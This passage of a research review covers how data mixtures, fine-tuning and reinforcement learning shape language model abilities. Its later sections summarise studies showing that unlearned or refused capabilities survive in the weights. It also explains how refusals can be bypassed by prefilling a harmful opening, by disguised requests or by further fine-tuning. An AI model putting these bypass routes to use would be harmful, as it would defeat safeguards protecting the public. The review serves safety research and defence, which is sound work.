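A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs is about 1/25,000 of the compute used in the first training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many model improvements help little at small scale and more as compute grows. The researchers themselves think that model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, and that small models gain more from clean data because they have less capacity to spare for poor text. This suggests that data's lead would be smaller in a frontier model.

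The tests also affect what counts as better data. The Pile, which includes code, patents, court opinions and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, which contains ordinary web pages. The researchers think this is because the tests consist mostly of questions in everyday English. A programming test might well have reversed the order. So the experiment supports only the claim that, for small models and easy tests, choosing text well saved more computing than six years of published model design. It doesn't show what share of recent progress at the leading companies came from data, especially since much of that progress came from reinforcement learning.

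### Facts a model stores but can't use

A mixture can contain the right facts in the wrong form. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on these biographies alone, for hundreds of passes, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

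| Biographies in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| One per person, with its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, worded differently | 41% |
| Five per person, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorized its text. Given a biography up to the point where a fact began, it predicted the first token of that fact more than 99% of the time. Yet it could answer few questions, and more than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model over five times as large also failed, and none of the fine-tuning settings the researchers tried solved the problem.

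To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the birth date, university and other details that came before it. A question supplies only the name, so the model lacked the details it needed to answer. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers identified nearly every fact before the text had mentioned any of them, so the model must have linked the facts to the name.

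The model trained on one biography per person could presumably still have found a person's employer by reciting the whole biography first. Fine-tuning taught it to answer immediately, so the result shows that it couldn't retrieve the facts when asked directly, but a different prompt might have worked.

Question-and-answer data in pretraining helped almost as much as varied wording. When a model trained from the start on one biography per person and questions about half the people, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. However, questions and answers made up four-fifths of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary text collections, and smaller shares worked less well.

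Facts are easier to learn from real pretraining text, because the web describes well-known people and events in many different ways. In the experiment, including varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large language models do. If so, a large model is most likely to fail on questions about facts that appear in only one document, or in many copies of the same document.

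The information was in the weights, but supervised fine-tuning could not get the model to answer questions with it. This is an exception to the view that post-training only has to direct what the model learned in pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning on a known mixture

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch on open mathematical text, so they knew all the data used in pretraining. The mixtures included up to three sets of problems with solutions, each in a recognizable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, in different layouts, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems.

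A small model pretrained on all three sets at first used all three formats. Before it had finished its first pass through the training problems, it was writing almost entirely in TinyGSM's format, and most of its gain in accuracy came in the same period. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end. The larger model, pretrained on the same mixture, ended up writing in prose, although prose had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's.

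Reinforcement learning didn't always favor the most accurate answer format, and a change in the pretraining mixture could change which one it favored. One small model was pretrained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Reinforcement learning shifted it to the TinyGSM format, which was more accurate. Another model, pretrained on OpenMathInstruct1 eight times, started with a similar split but shifted to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and ended up less accurate than the first.

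The mixture also had a large effect on results on MATH-500, a harder test that the reinforcement learning did not cover. These are the billion-weight models' scores.

| Problem sets in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

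The choice of mixture had made a difference of nearly 30 points before reinforcement learning, which added 4 to 10. OpenMathInstruct2 has an advantage because it was built partly from this test's training problems. But OpenMathInstruct1 draws on the same problems and helped far less, so resemblance to the test can't be the whole explanation. OpenMathInstruct2 is also about eight times as large, and a much stronger model wrote its solutions.

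The paper concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies one pattern from the pretraining data and suppresses the others. That describes the formats fairly, but the experiment wasn't designed to reveal new abilities. It tracked three solution formats that were all in the mixture and all worked on GSM8K, so the models had little need for a fourth. Abdulsalam and colleagues did see new combinations of steps when they made the familiar method too long to fit.

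### How much a model needs to have read

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pretraining exposure reinforcement learning needs to build on. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of invented arithmetic problems set in everyday scenes, such as a zoo or a school. One scene appeared in problems of up to 20 steps, while the other appeared rarely and only in two-step problems. They then used problems of every length from both scenes for reinforcement learning.

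When the rare scene made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the ability to solve longer problems to that scene. At 1%, the ability transferred for problems of up to 20 steps.

One percent of the training data can be a lot of text. It was 100 million tokens in this experiment and would be 59 billion in the first stage of Olmo 3. The total amount of text in the experiment stayed the same, so the share and the number of examples rose together, and we can't tell which mattered. If it was the number of examples, a large web collection probably contains enough text on all but the most obscure subjects.

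### Mid-training that made reinforcement learning work

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first ran the same reinforcement learning on two base models with 3 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Qwen's mathematics scores rose substantially. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and its scores rose only slightly or fell. This fits the earlier finding that no opening words could bring out ability in competition mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B.

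The team then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens before repeating the reinforcement learning. Two collections of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, raised the base model's scores by similar amounts. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro improved greatly, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus gained little and its output became repetitive again. Adding long worked reasoning helped further but made training unstable. Short worked solutions helped only when about 1% of the mixture was ordinary instructions and replies.

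In a longer run, checkpoints taken after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same when tested as base models, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. Methods like Olmix, which choose a mixture by testing base models, could therefore miss the text that matters most for the next stage of training.

The final recipe used 220 billion tokens and raised Llama's score on MATH-500 from 7.4% to between 25.8% and 31.4%, depending on the data in the last part. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long worked reasoning matched Qwen2.5. This shows that mathematical text was enough to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning. It doesn't prove that such text is why Qwen responds so well, because Alibaba keeps its data secret. As with ProRL, part of the benefit came from DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning, because its models generated some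 of the worked reasoning.

In *Where RL Breaks*, a paper from October, Wang and Chen (2026) tested a far smaller amount of data. They first ran reinforcement learning and looked for short phrases that marked failing solutions. For example, when OLMo 2 1B wrote "Let's recheck" on a GSM8K problem, it reached the right answer only 5.6% of the time. They searched OLMo 2's training text for passages containing such phrases, trained the base model on 35 million tokens of them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. For comparison, they did the same with passages containing neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table gives OLMo 2 1B's scores after reinforcement learning.

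| Test, and when the model read the passages | No extra text | Neutral phrases | Failure phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before mid-training | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Four mixed subjects, before mid-training | 43.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K, after mid-training | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Four mixed subjects, after mid-training | 52.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

Across all the models tested on these two tasks, the targeted text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings. It beat adding no text less consistently, because extra text sometimes lowers scores, as in the last row. Most comparisons also rest on a single run, and scores varied by about a point between runs. Larger amounts did worse, and a billion tokens of targeted text halved Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics and science tests, measured before reinforcement learning.

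Still, the approach is appealing because it needs so little text. OLMo 2's developers had already used nearly all of that text, so the experiment mainly changed how much weight those passages got.

The passages seem to have taught specific operations better than general habits. Before the extra training, none of the 56 solutions in which Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" was correct, compared with about half of 2,219 afterwards. OLMo 2 wrote "Let's recheck" nearly four times as often after the training, but its success rate in those solutions rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Wang and Chen suggest that a text can show how to invert a matrix, whereas rechecking helps only a model that can tell what went wrong. The matrix figures may overstate what Qwen3-4B learned, since it used the phrase about 40 times as often after the training and so probably used it on easier problems too.

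### Which abilities depend on the mixture

The data mixture affects factual knowledge more than any other ability. A model can't recall a fact that never appeared in its training data, and it may be unable to use one that appeared hundreds of times if the wording was always the same.

Skill in a subject such as mathematics also depends on the training text, but developers can add that text late. Llama learned much of its mathematics after Meta had finished pretraining it. This supports the view that ability comes from pretraining only if the later stage, called mid-training, counts as pretraining.

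The format of a model's solutions is the easiest of these to change. Reinforcement learning can switch a model from one format to another within a few thousand problems if the model already writes in both.

Nobody knows how large these effects are in a full-size model. Outsiders can look up what Olmo 3 was trained on, but they can't see what a different mixture would have produced. To find out, someone would have to train several models of a few billion weights and change one thing at a time. The most useful things to vary would be how many examples of a skill the data contains, how many ways it words each fact, and whether the material comes at the start, in mid-training or in supervised fine-tuning. Every model should then go through the same long reinforcement learning before being compared, because some of the differences in the Llama experiments did not show up in base-model scores.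 The series would need at least two sizes of model, since the dominant format in *Echo Chamber* changed with size.

Timing is probably the most valuable of these to test. Mid-training uses far less text than pretraining. If adding material then worked as well as including the same material from the start, developers could fix most gaps in a mixture without pretraining the model again.

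## Whether fine-tuning removes an ability or hides it

Mid-training gave Llama mathematical ability that it had not gained from Meta's pretraining. Developers sometimes want instead to remove something dangerous or private that a model has learned, so they fine-tune the model until its outputs no longer show it. If the model then fails every test, the ability may be gone, or it may still be in the weights, where another prompt or a little more training could bring it back.

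### Four outcomes that look alike from outside

An ability is *erased* if the weights no longer contain what it requires, as if the model had never learned it. It is *suppressed* if the original computation still works but something added later blocks or changes the result. It is *out of reach of ordinary prompts* if the usual prompts no longer elicit it but others do, like the mathematics that Olmo showed only after an opening such as "Okay". It is *gradually forgotten* if training on other things has degraded some of the weights it depends on.

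A good prompt can reveal the third outcome. When no prompt works, researchers can retrain the model on the ability and count the steps it needs, N, to reach some target score. They compare this with N₀, the number of steps needed by a similar model that never had the ability. The share of the work saved is

S = 1 − N/N₀

In a hypothetical example, a model that could decode Morse code before fine-tuning scores 0% afterward. A similar model that never saw Morse code needs 5,000 training steps to reach 90%.

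| What fine-tuning did to the ability | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt found | Steps to reach 90% | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased it | 0% | 0% | 5,000 | 0% |
| Suppressed it | 0% | 0% | 50 | 99% |
| Put it out of reach of ordinary prompts | 0% | 88% | 50 | 99% |
| Gradually wore it away | 0% | 10% | 2,000 | 60% |

Researchers can't distinguish the second row from the third by relearning speed, so they need the prompt search as well. The categories also overlap in practice, since some unusual prompt often brings out a suppressed ability, and an ability that keeps degrading is eventually erased.

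The control model in this comparison should have the same size and training, apart from the ability being tested, because a model that already knows other codes will probably learn Morse faster than one that knows none. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, uses much the same standard. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Further training on harmless text should not restore the missing content in the retrained model, so it shouldn't restore it in the unlearned model either.

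*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) formally measures how long relearning takes, based on the model's current loss on the forgotten data and how hard that loss is to reduce. The paper's bounds assume a loss surface shaped like a single smooth bowl, which a neural network's is not. I also doubt that unlearning should maximize this delay. If a model relearns an ability more slowly than a model that never had it, the extra delay comes from something that makes the model hard to train, not from greater ignorance. A different training method might get around that obstacle.

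### Counting a's and b's

Researchers can more easily tell whether an ability survives fine-tuning when they know how the network performs it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore used very simple tasks in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They made some models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program, such as one for counting the letter a, directly into a network's weights. They trained others, with about 3 million weights, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

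In the main experiment, the trained models learned during pretraining to count a's, b's or c's in a string. In one version b was the letter to count in only 0.1% of these problems, and in another it was 30%. The team then fine-tuned the models to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get full marks by counting the a's and adding one:

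answer(x) = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1

The team calls g a wrapper. It is a small new piece on top of an old ability, and it makes the ability look as if it has changed.

Models that had rarely encountered b in pretraining learned this shortcut. They counted b's well where the shortcut held and badly elsewhere, and their accuracy at counting a's soon collapsed. But when the team removed just 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve the counting of a's, that ability returned and the counting of b's got worse. Removing neurons adds nothing to a network, so the mechanism that then counted a's must already have been there. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal states, could also still recover the number of a's.

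Jain and colleagues then ran the relearning test, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining returned to counting a's accurately after 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps. The control, which had learned to count b's in pretraining but had never learned to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates.

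By the formula above, the first group saved between 78% and 98% of the steps, and the second only a third. But removing a few neurons had shown that the old ability was intact in models of this second kind. Retraining has to undo the wrapper as well as use the ability beneath it, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that much has been lost.

The team repeated the test on models that write short children's stories, which they had fine-tuned in several ways to leave out plot twists. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had twists again, compared with 31% for a control pretrained on stories without twists. These percentages are rough, since all but one in the set are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories for each. The difference between 44% and 31% would then be two stories. Some models had also never really stopped writing twists. The training loss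 is better evidence because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

### When the old ability did decline

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes did damage the ability. In the trained models, the probe became less accurate only when the model had rarely counted b's in pretraining and the team had also fine-tuned it at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate instead of a hundredth. The models made with Tracr stopped attending to a's only when the learning rate was large and the fine-tuning data lacked the shortcut.

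A plausible explanation is that these models had little they could reuse. If counting a's doesn't help with the new task, training has to develop a different ability, and larger steps let it do so by overwriting the old weights.

The paper covers fine-tuning at a low learning rate on a small dataset, which was normal in 2023, so it doesn't show that old abilities would survive today's much heavier post-training intact. Abilities that the new tasks don't use may fade, but developers can't rely on this to remove an ability they want gone.

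### Inside refusal training and unlearning

Two studies from 2024 looked for something like a wrapper in larger models. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied models trained to refuse unsafe requests. They built artificial requests from a task and an object, because a task such as "design" is harmless for a bicycle but harmful for a bomb. They ran similar tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

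A network layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so it passes on nothing from inputs in the matrix's null space, where Wx = 0. Safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, but it moved requests that the model treated as unsafe towards this null space. Safe and unsafe requests then formed separate clusters in the model's internal states. When a disguised harmful request produced internal states like those of a safe one, the change had little effect and the model processed it as usual.

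Here, fine-tuning suppresses the ability conditionally. The weights that would carry out the request are still there, and whether the model uses them depends on how it classifies the request.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined models after unlearning. Much of a network's factual knowledge seems to sit in its feed-forward layers, whose output is

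M = m · V, with m = f(Kx)

Here V is a list of value vectors, each holding some information, and m is a list of coefficients that set how much of each vector to add. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

One study used two common methods to make Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each unlearn ten well-known concepts. It then restored one component at a time to its original state and measured how far the output returned to what it was before unlearning, with 1 meaning complete recovery.

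| Restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention output, middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention output together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the stored vectors had no effect, so changes to them can't account for the apparent forgetting. The high score for the coefficients is weaker evidence than it looks, because they came from running the original model on the same question, and this close to the output they already contain much of that model's answer. The experiment shows that the last layers can still turn the right coefficients into the right words, but not that the unlearned model could have computed those coefficients.

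Hong and colleagues also found that as four unlearning methods changed the models' answers about the chosen concepts, answers to unrelated questions changed too. This fits their account, because changing how a model retrieves facts can affect all of them, whereas deleting one fact from storage should leave the others unchanged.

How far unlearning has gone may also depend on when it stops. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes models partway between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

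θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ, for t from 0 to 1

For much of the path, the model behaves almost as before. It then stops reproducing the target text word for word, but its knowledge of the content declines only later. A developer who tested only for copied text could stop too soon and conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Abilities that developers "unlearned" through fine-tuning have repeatedly come back after a little further training. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) report this about their own method in *Exclusive Unlearning*. The method goes further than most by training a model towards random output on everything except what it should keep, such as medicine. The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 scored 71% on GSM8K before it was confined to medicine and 0.4% afterwards. Harmful answers also almost disappeared, but they partly returned after modest further training on ordinary instructions.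 Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the harmful capabilities had been "suppressed rather than fully erased", and they recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

### Judgments that a model represents but misreads

In these cases, developers were trying to remove an ability. Post-training can also unintentionally disconnect a model's answers from what it represents, and it can bring the two closer together. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judgments with known right answers.

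One task was to say whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock compared the models' answers with linear probes of their internal states, using the same scale for both:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative value means human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

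The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and 2.66 on newspaper articles. A d′ of 1.35 means ranking an AI text above a human one about 83% of the time. The models' own answers mostly had a d′ near or below zero. Post-training made these answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average fall in d′ of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning.

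These results don't establish that post-training hid an ability to detect AI-written text. A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes show mainly that the texts contain clues and that the models encode them. The base models weren't good at the task either.

The second task is more convincing. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, which requires knowing the geography and applying the "not". Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. But d′ for the base models' own answers was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model. After supervised fine-tuning, it rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test allows. Post-training had connected the models' answers to a distinction they could already make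 internally.

To find where the change took place, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model at chosen points in the prompt. From about the middle layers onward, the states after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, accounted for the difference. In the earlier layers of OLMo 2, fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented the negated statement itself, and swapping in only those states transferred up to 82% of the improvement. So for some models and tasks, but not all, fine-tuning leaves the representation fixed and changes only how the model uses it.

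The fine-tuning data may explain why judgments of truth improved and judgments of authorship declined. A search of the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge who wrote a text. Laubrock tested this explanation by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

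| Texts judged | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same collection | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correctly labeled news articles made the model worse than chance at telling AI from human writing in chat messages, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats. Probes still detected authorship in the chats about as well as before. The fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the wrong clues, though a tester who looked only at the answers might have concluded that it had destroyed the model's ability.

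Labeled examples in the prompt recovered part of the performance lost in the original post-training. With 16 examples, most models improved, but the post-trained version still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. This case falls somewhere between suppression and an ability that ordinary prompts don't reach.

### Knowledge that never went in

If fine-tuning mostly hides knowledge, a developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge could keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

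Their filter first searched each document for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. In the second version, a small language model checked the flagged mid-training documents and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share of mid-training data removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The team repeated some text when training the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

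For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles the internal states a model normally produces when it processes harmful text. In tests without retraining, it kept the knowledge out of the model's answers about as well as filtering did, and neither method did much harm to general ability.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the subjects removed from their pretraining data, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Those articles could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have had it all along.

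The filtered models could still use biology information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant summary. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read about biology, so an assistant with a search tool could look up some of the missing facts. Circuit breaking did interfere with the use of supplied text, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together, but no combination resisted retraining and supplied text at once.

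Several things limit the result. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public version of the multiple-choice test, where always picking the longest answer gets 46%. They used stricter versions of the test to rule out such tricks, but the model still had only modest knowledge to lose. A larger model might also relearn faster. And 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, so the experiment shows that recovery is slow but not how much text it would take. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the test and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make.

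They also think filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. That would explain why filtering alone backfired in *Safety Pretraining*.

### What would count as proof of removal

No test can prove that fine-tuning has removed an ability, because someone may later recover it with a better prompt or retraining method, and a single recovery can show that it was still there. Researchers can establish at most that the ability is no easier to restore than to teach to a model that never had it.

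The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so a research group could use them to test whether an unlearning method removes an ability or hides it. The group could apply the method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one. It should search equally hard for good prompts for both models and probe the internal states of both. It should then retrain both on the same data at several learning rates and compare the whole course of relearning, because a single step count can mislead, as Jain and colleagues' counting models show. If the unlearned model relearns at the same pace as the filtered one throughout, removal is the best explanation. If it relearns much more slowly, the method has probably just made it hard to train.

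A model can relearn facts quickly even if it hasn't kept them, so speed alone leaves some doubt. A better test would use facts that the model can't work out or pick up elsewhere, such as the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used. Researchers could teach a model facts about 1,000 invented people, apply the unlearning method to all of those facts, retrain the model on 500 of the people and test it on the other 500. The retraining text would contain nothing about the second group, so if the model scored higher than both guessing and a control model, the extra correct answers would have to come from information still in its weights.

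A company with a single frontier model has no version pretrained without the unwanted data to use as a control, and training one would usually cost too much. It could compare unlearned and filtered versions of smaller models and check whether the gap between them grows or shrinks with size. For the full-size model, it could report only how much retraining the safeguard had withstood, on what data and with what methods.

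## How firmly post-training holds behaviour in place

Most developers rely on post-training to stop a model from using dangerous abilities, rather than trying to remove those abilities. This matches OpenAI's 2023 view that control comes from post-training.

OpenAI reported when it announced GPT-4 that the model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Post-training probably produced much of that improvement, but the two models also had different pretraining. OpenAI had removed some disallowed material, such as inappropriate erotic content, from GPT-4's pretraining data. The figure is also relative, so a fall from 50% to 9% and a fall from 5% to 0.9% would both be reported as 82%.

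Comparing a base model with its own chat version is more informative. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two such pairs and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, while the chat version gave none. For Google's Gemma 7B, the rate was 85.4% before post-training and 2.1% after. Post-training therefore prevented nearly all harmful answers from these models when the requests were made plainly.

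### Refusals that depend on the opening words

When given harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of these words, Qi and colleagues made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, though neither base model had safety training. In pretraining text, writers who apologize and decline to provide something rarely go on to provide it.

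Safety training could therefore succeed by changing only the first few words of an answer. To check whether it had, the team took a harmful answer y to each instruction x and measured, at every position k, how far the chat model's prediction of the next token differed from the base model's:

Dₖ = KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

The chat model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but were much closer after that.

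The probability of a whole harmful answer h shows why this is enough to pass an ordinary test:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to begin one. Neither SFT nor RLHF gives the model much reason to stop once it has begun. In SFT, the refusals people write start from the first word, because nobody naturally gives half of a dangerous answer and then declines. In RLHF, the model is rewarded or penalized for answers it writes itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning to learn from.

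Some of the decline in Dₖ probably has nothing to do with safety, because Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models also agree more as an answer to an ordinary prompt goes on. The chat models' behavior is stronger evidence. Once enough of a harmful answer was in place, they continued it with harmful content more than half the time. Qi and colleagues argue that several known ways around safeguards work because they get a model past its opening refusal.

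### Training a model to stop partway

Their first remedy was to train the model to recover after a harmful answer has begun, a situation that ordinary training leaves out. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to switch to the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

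This training cut the success rates of the attacks tested on the finished model from a range of 37% to 84% to a range of 1% to 19%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safeguards.

The second remedy protects the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual training signal for the token at position t by

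wₜ = 2σ(βₜ [log π_chat(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)])

where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far, π is the model in training, and σ is the function that squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are the same, so w is 1. As training makes a token more likely than it was in the chat model, w falls towards zero and the pressure eases. The team set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 from the sixth. If training has made a token ten times as likely as before, w is about 0.02 with the first setting and 0.89 with the second. The opening therefore stays close to where it was while the rest of the answer can change.

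The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions that Llama 2's chat version complied with after further training on different data.

| Further training on | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Protected fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

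Protection reduced how much arithmetic Llama learned (37.4% correct compared with 41.7%) but not how much Gemma learned. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models through its own service could use this method. The method can't protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever has the weights also chooses the training objective.

Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the training method and isn't a fixed property of the models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with safety training in stages. Staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO.

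A model may also represent that its answer is harmful without acting on it, as with the judgments of truth in the previous section. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer goes on, a model's internal states distinguish it more and more clearly from a harmless one. The distinction is hard to read at the ordinary words of the answer but easy at the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn. Software can insert those tokens partway through an answer and check the model's state there.

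### The argument from compression

Qi and colleagues explain how safety training can be incomplete, but not why a model would tend to revert to its pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on the relative sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets.

Their argument starts from the fact that pretraining loss, counted in bits, is the length of a compressed copy of the data. A model with limited capacity has to compress everything it trains on, so they treat the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and any later fine-tuning data D₃ as one pool. In that pool each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

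p(y) = Σᵢ |Dᵢ| pᵢ(y) / Σᵢ |Dᵢ|

Because D₁ is enormous, p lies very close to p₁, the best possible prediction for the pretraining data. A small shift in p therefore barely worsens the compression of D₁, but it worsens the compression of D₂ much more because p is far from the best prediction for the alignment data. Ji and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, adding a little of D₃ worsens the compression of D₂ roughly k times as fast as that of D₁, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, alignment should deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as the model's fit to the pretraining data.

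Taken literally, the pooled model makes a wrong prediction even before any later fine-tuning. Suppose a million pretraining documents bear on some kind of harmful request and 10% of them contain a refusal, while all 10,000 alignment examples do. The pooled model would then predict a refusal rate of 10.9%, but Llama 2's chat version refused practically every harmful instruction. Alignment data comes last in real training and has far more influence than its size implies, so the theorem can at most describe a tendency.

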